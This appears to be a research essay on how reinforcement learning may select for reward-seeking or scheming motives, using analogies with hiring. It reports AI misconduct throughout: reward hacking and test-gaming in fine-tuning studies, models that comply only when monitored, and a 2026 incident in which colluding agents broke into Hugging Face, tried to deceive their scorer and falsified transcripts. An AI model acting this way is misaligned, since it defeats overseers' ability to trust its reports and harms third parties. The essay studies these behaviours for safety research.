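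Varied training might also favour reward-seeking. If a model learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks can strengthen a habit of aiming at reward, while each task strengthens its own skills. Turner mentions this, but replies that such training selects equally hard for policies that do the rewarded activities. For a language model, following instructions is also a habit that works across tasks, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over it.

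Turner's post is right that training on reward does not automatically produce reward-seeking. But its prediction that reward-seekers are unlikely is much less secure for language models, because it depends on what the network already contains when reinforcement learning begins.

### An illustration with odds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a model's starting tendencies and its grader can combine. Suppose a model approaches each task either as a task-doer or as a score-seeker, that these two profiles never change, and that the odds start at 99 to 1 for the task-doer. Each update multiplies a profile's weight by e raised to the power of its average reward. If the score-seeker earns S on average and the task-doer earns T, the odds for the score-seeker after n updates are

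(1/99) × e^(n(S − T)).

If the two earn equal reward, S − T is zero and the odds don't change. Suppose instead that in one task out of 20, an honest attempt fails and earns nothing, but a trick that passes the tests earns a full point. The score-seeker then earns 0.05 more on average, and each update multiplies its odds by e^0.05. The odds are even when e^(0.05n) = 99, so n = ln 99 / 0.05, or about 92 updates.

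| Updates | Score-seeker's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 46 | 9% |
| 92 | 50% |
| 138 | 91% |
| 184 | 99% |

Suppose the developers notice the problem after 92 updates and repair the tests. The two profiles then earn equal reward again, so the odds stop shifting, but they don't return to their original value.

For the odds to move back, the score-seeker must score lower than the task-doer. The developers could add a monitor that catches a share q of the tricks, and give each caught trick minus one point instead of plus one. The score-seeker's advantage becomes 0.05 × (1 − 2q), which is negative if the monitor catches more than half. But a capable score-seeker may learn which tricks the monitor catches and avoid only those. It then scores at least as high as the task-doer, and the odds never move back.

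The multiplication rule makes it easier for rare profiles to spread, because their odds grow at the same rate however seldom they act. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the network learns only from what it does. If the method has one adjustable number for each profile and p is the score-seeker's share, the logarithm of the score-seeker's odds rises on average by 2p(1 − p) × 0.05 per update, compared with 0.05 under the multiplication rule. Starting from odds of 99 to 1 against, the score-seeker takes about 1,080 updates to reach even odds. Starting from a million to one against, it takes about ten million, compared with 276 under the multiplication rule.

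This supports Turner's emphasis on what is already in the network. Training may not strengthen a motive that almost never influences behaviour, even if acting on it would earn more reward. It is much more likely to strengthen the motive of aiming at the score if a pretrained model already does so in one attempt out of a hundred.

In real networks, the two profiles overlap and can change during training. Rewarding a task-doer for good code also improves the coding skills that a score-seeker would use. If a task-doer keeps earning reward for code that only looks right, its idea of a finished task may gradually change.

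### How far ahead a reward-seeker looks

The danger from a reward-seeker depends largely on whose reward it seeks and over what period. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI takeover that would take at least six months to succeed. A policy that cares only about reward in the current episode has no reason to help if the episode is shorter than that, and it might even reveal other systems' plans if this earned it more reward. A policy that cares about later rewards could have reason to cooperate.

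*Fitness-Seekers*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research in January 2026, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. If developers ask a model after each task whether it cheated, and reward its answer separately, the answer is a separate episode even though it belongs to the same conversation. A policy that seeks reward only in the current episode loses nothing by confessing that it cheated in the previous one, but a policy that seeks total reward across episodes might lie so that the developers don't close the loophole.

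Redwood Research treats reward on the episode as one of several aims that could earn similar scores. A policy might aim at something narrower, such as the reward that follows each single action. In reinforcement learning, the return on an action at time t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount on later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount (γ = 1), every action has the same return, which is the reward for the whole episode. A policy that aims at return on the action then behaves just like one that aims at reward on the episode, and training can't tell them apart. Redwood Research thinks the narrower policy might be safer, because nobody can take over the world in one action.

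An aim could also be wider. Redwood Research describes influence-seekers, which aim to keep shaping how the model behaves, even if that means giving up some reward.

Researchers disagree about whether a reward-seeker's aim is likely to extend beyond the episode. Where one episode can affect another, as in the confession example, training weakens a policy that gives up reward now to gain more later. Reasoning about later episodes also uses computation without increasing reward in the current one. Both points favour an aim limited to the current episode.

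But if each task is isolated, the policy can never give up reward in one episode to gain more in another. The wide and narrow aims then earn almost equal reward, as in the first case of the odds example, and which one the model learns depends largely on its starting tendencies. People usually write about an AI model as a single thing with a single name, so pretraining may incline it to treat every copy's reward as its own. A policy with this wide aim might also avoid sacrificing current reward to keep training from changing its aim, which would make it close to a schemer.

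Developers also select for motives when they choose which models to keep. Carlsmith proposes honest tests, in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own reward and see what it does. A model that cares only about the current episode should accept if it believes the offer, while one that cares about later episodes may decline so that it stays in use. Redwood Research warns that if developers keep rejecting the models that accept, they may end up with influence-seekers or schemers that are harder to notice.

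On balance, a narrow aim seems more likely if training lets episodes affect each other. Otherwise, training gives little evidence about which aim a reward-seeker will have.

### Where the comparison with hiring breaks down

The recruitment models all assume a candidate who compares the job with her outside option. A policy doesn't choose to be trained and has no outside option, so raising its rewards can't attract a different kind of candidate. Higher rewards would speed up the shift between profiles without changing its direction. In the odds example, doubling all the rewards would double the score-seeker's advantage to 0.10, and the profiles would be level after 46 updates instead of 92.

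The pretrained model's tendencies are the nearest thing to an applicant pool. Developers can alter them by changing the text the model is trained on before reinforcement learning begins, much as recruitment posters in Zambia changed who applied. But because a model's tendencies share one network, strengthening one can alter the others, which doesn't happen with a pool of separate people.

Training also alters the candidate. At Safelite, Lazear could separate the extra output of the same installers from the effect of changes in staff. When a training update changes a network, it is unclear whether the same policy now behaves differently or a different policy has replaced it. The agency worried that pay per visit would sour devoted assistants on the work or drive them away. In training, these effort and selection effects merge into a single process.

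Choosing which model to release does resemble hiring, however. Developers often train several models, or save several versions of one, and compare them before choosing. The candidates don't change during the comparison, so this is selection in the ordinary sense.

The grader also has less evidence about motives than an employer does. In Uganda, Deserranno could ask women about past volunteering before they knew of a job, but much of what developers know about a model comes from training and tests, where a reward-seeker has a reason to behave well. Delfgaauw and Dur's employer doesn't need low pay as a filter if she can observe motivation directly. The AI counterpart would be a reliable way to read a network's motives from its internal workings, which Carlsmith doesn't assume developers will have.

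The table shows what happens to some results from the earlier research when the candidate is a policy.

| Result for people | What it depends on | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay can make the average applicant less motivated | People compare the job with their outside option | Loses its premise |
| The ablest applicant may also be the most devoted | Able people have to give up more to take the job | Loses its premise |
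| Pay can tell applicants what a job is for | People interpret the pay before they decide | Changes form: no one applies, but rewards may still teach a model what its developers want |
| Chances to cheat can attract people who cheat | Cheats gain more from the job than others do | Survives, because cheats earn more reward |
| Equal results can hide different motives | Results don't measure motives | Survives |

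The loss of the link between ability and devotion matters most for safety. In the Zambian model, that link protected an employer who hired the most able applicant, but a developer who picks the highest-scoring model has no similar protection. If the tests have loopholes, a capable model that seeks high scores will probably find more of them than a weak one, so picking the top scorer may select for the wrong motive.

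The result about cheating also holds in training, but for a different reason. In Hanna and Wang's model, dishonest people choose government jobs because they expect to profit from them. Training reinforces a score-seeking policy because its tricks raise its score, so the policy doesn't have to choose anything. This makes the argument simpler for training, and it works even if the policy can't predict which tasks will have loopholes.

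### A second draw for models

A counterpart for models to the double randomization in Rwanda might go like this:

1. Make several copies of one pretrained model.
2. Draw lots to decide which copies train with sound tests and which with tests that have loopholes.
3. Stop training and make two copies of each resulting model.
4. Give one copy of each pair the belief that the grader rewards honest work, and the other the belief that it rewards tricks.
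5. Compare how all of them behave on new tasks.

Differences between models with the same belief but different training would correspond most closely to the selection effect, although they would include everything else that training changed. Differences between two copies with the same training but different beliefs would correspond to the effort effect. Copying gives researchers an advantage over economists, who never see what the same teacher would have done in the same year under the other contract. But a thousand copies of one trained model are like one recruit observed a thousand times, so the experiment would need many separate training runs, just as the Zambian study needed many districts.

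The fourth step is the hardest, because a model may not believe what its instructions claim about the grader. To address this, Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, further train a model on invented textbooks, news articles and academic papers that treat a claim as true. In one version, they train one copy of the model on documents implying that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write certain loops in code, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers ordinary loops. They train a second copy on documents that reverse these preferences.

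The second authority is there to rule out other explanations. If the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might adopt list comprehensions because it inferred that users like them too, or simply because it had read so much about them. With the authorities opposed, it has to side with one. Write f for list comprehensions and ¬f for loops. With G for what the grader prefers and D for what the other authority prefers, the measure is

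grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f),

where rate_f is how often the model uses list comprehensions instead of loops. If one copy does so 80 percent of the time when the grader prefers them, and the other copy does so 30 percent of the time when the grader prefers loops, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the other authority would have a negative gap.

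The subtraction also removes any general liking for list comprehensions that both copies share, much as disappointment can cancel out in the Rwandan design. But the documents do change the model, and if one set is more persuasive than the other, that difference won't cancel out.

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as how much a model's beliefs about the grader's preferences causally affect its behaviour. This lets researchers measure a motive without asking the model about it. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to earlier and later versions of a model from one training run, and the later versions tended to side with the grader more. Their comparison is something like the second draw without the first, because they didn't randomly assign models to train with sound or faulty graders. It suggests that the model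 changed during training, but it can't show whether loopholes caused the change.

Højmark and colleagues point out that the grader gap doesn't distinguish a policy that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. A schemer and a reward-on-the-episode seeker could have the same gap. Carlsmith's honest test might help separate them. A policy that follows the grader closely but turns down an offer to control its own reward would look more like a schemer, unless it didn't believe the offer.

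## Experiments on which motives training brings out

If an assistant at the home-care agency pads one expense claim, her manager may look at the rest of her work to find out whether she is careless with forms or dishonest in general. Researchers examine models in a similar way. They train a model to do one narrow thing, then test it on unrelated tasks to see how far the change has spread.

Many of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on questions paired with answers to make those answers more likely, without scoring the model's own attempts. They therefore show what a model learns from examples of a behaviour, which may differ from what it learns by discovering the behaviour itself and being rewarded for it.

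### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also became more likely to express anti-human views in conversations unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the result with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and found that training on either of two other sets of examples also made the model sometimes give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. One set showed reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The other expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Matched sets of ordinary examples, such as popular tastes, didn't have this effect.

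Something broader than a coding habit must have changed, but we can't tell from the answers what the model's choices aim at. It might aim at harm, or it might be imitating the sort of character who would write bad code. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" a malign intent behind the examples and shifts away from its usual helpful character. That explanation is plausible for the insecure code, but less so for the recorder solos, which don't seem malign.

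### Asking for the bad behaviour

Tan and colleagues tested their explanation with a technique called inoculation prompting:

1. Take training examples that contain an unwanted behaviour.
2. Add an instruction to each example that asks for the behaviour.
3. Train the model on the examples.
4. Remove the instruction and test the model.

In a simple demonstration, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals.

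In the emergent misalignment experiments, the instruction used during training was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced misaligned answers after all three kinds of training, but the models still showed the narrow habit they were trained on when the instruction was removed. Models trained on insecure code with and without the instruction both wrote insecure code, but they answered other questions differently. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that the same behaviour can come with different wider tendencies.

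Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the technique on four tasks. In the main coding experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on reward hacks. Each training answer passed the one test the model could see by writing in the expected result, and would have failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such code, the trained model hacked less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained without that instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, it also solved more problems than it had before training, probably because the examples also taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

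The technique generally worked best with instructions that strongly brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. The table shows how strong this correlation was. The coding figure comes from a second model, Mixtral Instruct.

| Task | Unwanted habit in the training answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Writing in the expected test result | 0.57 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Giving higher scores if a review mentions ambiance | 0.90 |
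| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user | 0.57 |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Insulting people | 0.69 |

Small changes in wording could matter a lot. On the divisor task, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers, but telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct worked much less well.

### Why the instruction changes what a model learns

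Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model chooses between two answers and gives the one in the training example probability P. Standard fine-tuning on that example raises the log-odds of the answer in proportion to 1 − P. If the model would hack only 1 percent of the time without being asked, the increase is proportional to 0.99. If it would hack 90 percent of the time when asked, the increase is proportional to 0.10, about a tenth as large.

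This explanation is incomplete, because none of Wichers and colleagues' instructions made Qwen 2 hack before training, yet they still reduced the hacking it learned. The model may have learned to associate the hacks with the instruction during training, and then stopped hacking when the instruction was removed. The instruction's content must also matter, because unrelated instructions worked much less well in both papers.

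In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model to write in capitals when told that it was Alice and in Spanish when told that it was Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations then worked as inoculation for that model, but not for one that hadn't learned them. The effect apparently depends on what the instruction means to the model.

In an experiment in Uganda, Deserranno found that high pay put off former health volunteers, and she argued that it made the job look commercial. Inoculation prompting may work in a similar way. The training answers correspond to the pay, and the instruction affects what they imply. Insecure code suggests a malicious author if nobody asked for it, but an obedient one if someone did. This comparison is an inference from the two sets of results, and no experiment has tested whether the same mechanism explains both.

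The inoculation experiments isolate the effect of meaning better than the Ugandan leaflets could, because they change the instruction and keep the answers the same, while the leaflets changed both expected earnings and the impression of the job. But the leaflets influenced a decision to apply, whereas the instruction only affects which changes to the network make the answer more likely.

Inoculation also seems unlikely to remove the bad tendency. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, although this instruction was not used in training and contained no request for malicious behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated GPT-4.1 models also gave misaligned answers under several other instructions, some of them benign. A developer who tested such a model only with ordinary prompts would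 overestimate its safety. These results are what one would expect if the model had learned the tendency and tied it to certain contexts.

### Honest answers that taught hacking

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) did roughly the opposite of inoculation in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They asked a model to hack, kept only the answers in which it didn't, and deleted the request before training.

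Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test case. The model could pass every test only by writing a special exception for the incorrect one. They urged the model to pass the tests even if this took such exceptions, and told it that it would otherwise get no reward. The model hacked the tests in this way 28 percent of the time. The researchers generated ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used an AI judge and manual checks to remove any remaining hacks. That left 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning and its honest final code.

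They then trained two copies of the model on these same examples of honest code, one with the instruction removed and the other with it left in. On new problems of the same kind, the first copy hacked significantly more than the original model, and the second hacked less.

The reasoning probably explains this. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20 percent. In some, it considered adding an exception for the wrong test but then wrote the correct code. Training on these texts without the instruction taught the model to think about the tests when nobody had asked it to. Similarly, recruits at the home-care agency might learn to think about padding claims if they shadowed assistants who never did it but constantly talked about how it could be done.

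Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less, presumably because the honest endings influenced them more than the talk of tests did. But every model hacked more when trained without the instruction than when trained with it. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend only on hidden patterns in GPT-4o-mini's writing that a copy of the same model would pick up.

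One of their comparisons is less convincing. They write that training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks, but the "ordinary" training kept the instruction, which amounts to inoculation prompting. As a reader pointed out, that model may have learned to hack when told to. Training on hacks without the instruction is a fairer comparison, and it produced the most hacking.

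The experiment is a warning for anyone who selects models by results, because a grader that catches every hack can still strengthen a way of thinking that leads to hacks later, if that thinking comes before honest answers. But the evidence comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and Azarbal and colleagues say this effect is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. They also didn't train a model on the code alone, which would have tested whether the extra hacking came from the reasoning texts.

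Turner, who suggested the experiment, sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. Another reader distinguished two claims. The first, which is hardly in doubt, is that training a model on a written line of reasoning makes it more likely to write such reasoning. The second and stronger claim is that training also strengthens the hidden process that produced the answer, though some other process might produce the same words more easily. The experiment supports the first claim much more directly. It shows that a habit of thinking about tests can spread into behaviour, but not that the model came to value passing them.

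### Motives that learn faster

If two motives earn the same reward, one may still become dominant because training strengthens it sooner. This is easier to study in small artificial worlds. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, with some agents learning one goal and others learning two in succession. If the rewarded object is always a red triangle, an agent that heads for anything red does as well as one that heads for any triangle, so the two can be distinguished only in a new maze with a red square and a blue triangle.

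The paper borrows from psychologists' models of how animals learn associations, and proposes that a few hidden quantities determine which goal an agent pursues. The best-known model of this kind, which Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972, shows how speed can matter. Let V_c and V_s be how strongly an animal associates a colour and a shape with a reward of size 1. After each reward, they change by

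ΔV_c = a_c(1 − V_c − V_s) and ΔV_s = a_s(1 − V_c − V_s),

where a_c and a_s are learning speeds. The bracket is the part of the reward that the animal didn't expect. Suppose colour is twice as noticeable as shape, so a_c is 0.2 and a_s is 0.1. After one reward the strengths are 0.2 and 0.1, after two they are 0.34 and 0.17, and they end up at two thirds and one third. Both cues predicted the reward perfectly, but colour took most of the credit because it learned faster.

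The order in which the animal learns the cues also matters. If it has already learned to expect the whole reward from colour, the bracketed term is zero and it learns nothing about shape. By analogy, a model that already earns full reward by aiming at the score might get little training towards the task itself. The analogy is loose, since heading for red things is a much simpler aim than those that worry safety researchers, and an agent in a small maze may have no notion of its own reward.

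A model might also learn reward-seeking faster if training is varied, since every kind of task gives it practice. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over several kinds of task, and improves at whatever it practises. In 1 percent of attempts it works out what the grader rewards, and in the rest it relies on skills specific to that kind of task. If working out the grader is a single skill that carries over completely between tasks, the model practises it 100 times. The other 9,900 attempts are divided among the specific skills, so each of those gets less practice as the number of kinds of task grows.

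With 10 kinds of task, each task-specific skill gets 990 attempts and improves far more than the skill of reading the grader. With 1,000 kinds, each gets about 10 attempts, and the skill of reading the grader improves much more. The two improve equally at 99 kinds. That threshold would rise to 999 if the model considered the grader in only one attempt out of 1,000. It would fall to 33 if the model instead learned three times as much from each attempt in which it considered the grader. More varied training can therefore favour reward-seeking even when the model starts with very little of it.

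The numbers are invented, and the assumptions favour reward-seeking. Real skills carry over in part, and some that carry over widely, such as arithmetic, have nothing to do with the grader. Testing the idea would require measuring, in small language models, how quickly each habit improves and how far it carries over.

### The same training on different models

A model's starting tendencies could also determine which motive training brings out. *Training Natural Schemers* (October 2026) tested this by putting several models through the same reinforcement learning in a simulated sales job. Each model first trained on invented documents adapted to its real developer. The main measure was the gap between a model's compliance rate when it seemed to be monitored and its rate when it didn't. A gap of 1 means that the model always complied in the first case and never in the second.

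In Qwen3.8-27B, the gap rose from 0.03 before reinforcement learning to about 1. Kimi's gap also started small and rose to nearly 1. But in the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, the gap started at 0.31 and had not changed significantly when training stopped. Nemotron-Ultra's gap was 0.08 at the start and small at the end, and the paper describes the model's main motive as following policy.

The same training had very different effects on different models, as one would expect from the comparison with an applicant pool. But a model's initial gap did not predict its final gap well. This may be partly because of when training stopped. One run of Qwen3.5-397B met the stopping rule early, and its gap reached 0.87 when training continued to step 20.

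A large gap shows that a model's behaviour depends on monitoring, but not why. The model might be avoiding a penalty, protecting plans for later, or following a rule it has learned about when compliance matters. A small gap can also be misleading, because a model that doesn't notice monitoring can't respond to it, whatever its motives are. Two smaller Nemotron models had almost no gap before reinforcement learning, but they noticed the sign of monitoring only 6 to 10 percent of the time.

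### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is useful evidence because nobody designed it to reveal motives. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI.

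The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string, the flag. About 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages.

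Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any exercise. Submitting it would apparently have worked, but the instructions said that agents would fail if they used any approach other than the one prescribed. The agents expected the scorer to check this by reading their transcripts (the records of what they had done). OpenAI hadn't included such a check, but the agents spent days working on ways to deceive it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

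METR had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list each agent's reasons. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
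| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main reason for around 60 percent of the break-ins, and finding solutions or transcripts was the main reason for roughly 30 percent. Many agents were confident that their exercise was impossible, so they can't have expected breaking in to help them do it honestly. Such break-ins are much better evidence that an agent is aiming at the score than an ordinary reward hack, which could also come from misunderstanding what the task requires.

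Some of the agents' behavior fits less well with the idea that each sought its own reward. Several ran experiments that risked or ended their own attempts so that others could learn about the scorer. In its reasoning, one called such a step altruistic. But agents that had seen the computed flag too early expected to fail anyway, and others used this to persuade them that they had nothing to lose. An agent that did have something to lose deleted its own experiment shortly before submitting because the risk to its score seemed too high.

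The agents may have treated every copy's success as partly their own, which is the wider kind of reward-seeking that Redwood Research describes. A simpler explanation is that they took messages from other agents as instructions out of habit. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. METR didn't investigate this.

According to OpenAI's own report, as covered in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed with one another were among the hardest 22 percent. This seems to be only weak evidence that the agents badly wanted to solve them. Few people ask for help with an easy problem, so the figure would probably be high whatever the agents wanted.

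METR's percentages also describe an unusual group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the message board had usually been stuck on an impossible exercise, so the percentages don't measure how common the same motives are among agents with a fair task. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, however, over 90 percent soon joined it.

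The investigation did not determine whether training had selected for these motives. If the agents had met many impossible tasks in training, only those that cheated would have earned reward on them, much as chances to cheat may attract dishonest people to a job. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations of serious incidents to cover which motives were at work and how training produced them. But METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

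### Reading motives from transcripts

METR bases its account of the agents' motives largely on their written reasoning, which is more informative than their actions alone. An agent could break into a server for almost any reason, but if it writes about how the scorer will read its transcript, it reveals at least part of its plan.

The agents had little apparent reason to disguise this reasoning. At least 20 percent showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7 percent managed to falsify some record of their actions, though only in small and obvious tests. But they didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, and one wrote that its thoughts might not be recorded. In the cases METR examined, the tampering was meant to fool the automated scorer, not human readers. This makes these agents' reasoning more credible than the falsified records of their actions, though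 agents that expected people to read their thoughts might write them differently.

The classification of motives is less reliable. Most transcripts were extremely long, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, though about 5 percent of the agents involved were running on that same model. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR didn't have time to check the model's list of reasons closely, and warns that an agent looking for other agents' transcripts may have wanted them for information about the scorer. The split between 60 and 30 percent is therefore rough, but only very large errors would overturn the finding that almost all the agents were interested in the scorer.

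Written reasoning can also leave out a motive. Azarbal and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to do almost anything to pass the tests, but 68 percent of the reasoning texts they kept contained no stated intention to pass them. The instruction may have had no effect on those answers, or it may have affected them without appearing in the text. When the model did consider a hack in its reasoning, the code it then wrote was still honest, so the mention of a motive doesn't prove that the motive decided the outcome.

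Even complete and sincere reasoning would probably not reveal the final aim, because learning how the scorer works could serve a schemer, a policy that wants reward for its own sake, or an agent that understood its task as satisfying the scorer. That last interpretation isn't unreasonable, given instructions that threatened failure for the wrong method.

To tell some of these motives apart, researchers would have to change what the agents believe and see how they act, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders. Researchers could, for example, convince half of the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that want to pass should then submit the computed flag and stop. Agents that want to solve the exercise as intended should keep looking for the weakness or report that it can't be used, and agents that mainly want to help the group should keep working on the message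 board.

METR couldn't try this with the internal OpenAI model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and closed it to researchers. One reader of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, complained online that the investigators apparently couldn't run experiments that changed one factor at a time. The transcripts show what the agents did under one set of beliefs, but without the model, nobody can test whether different beliefs would have changed their behavior.
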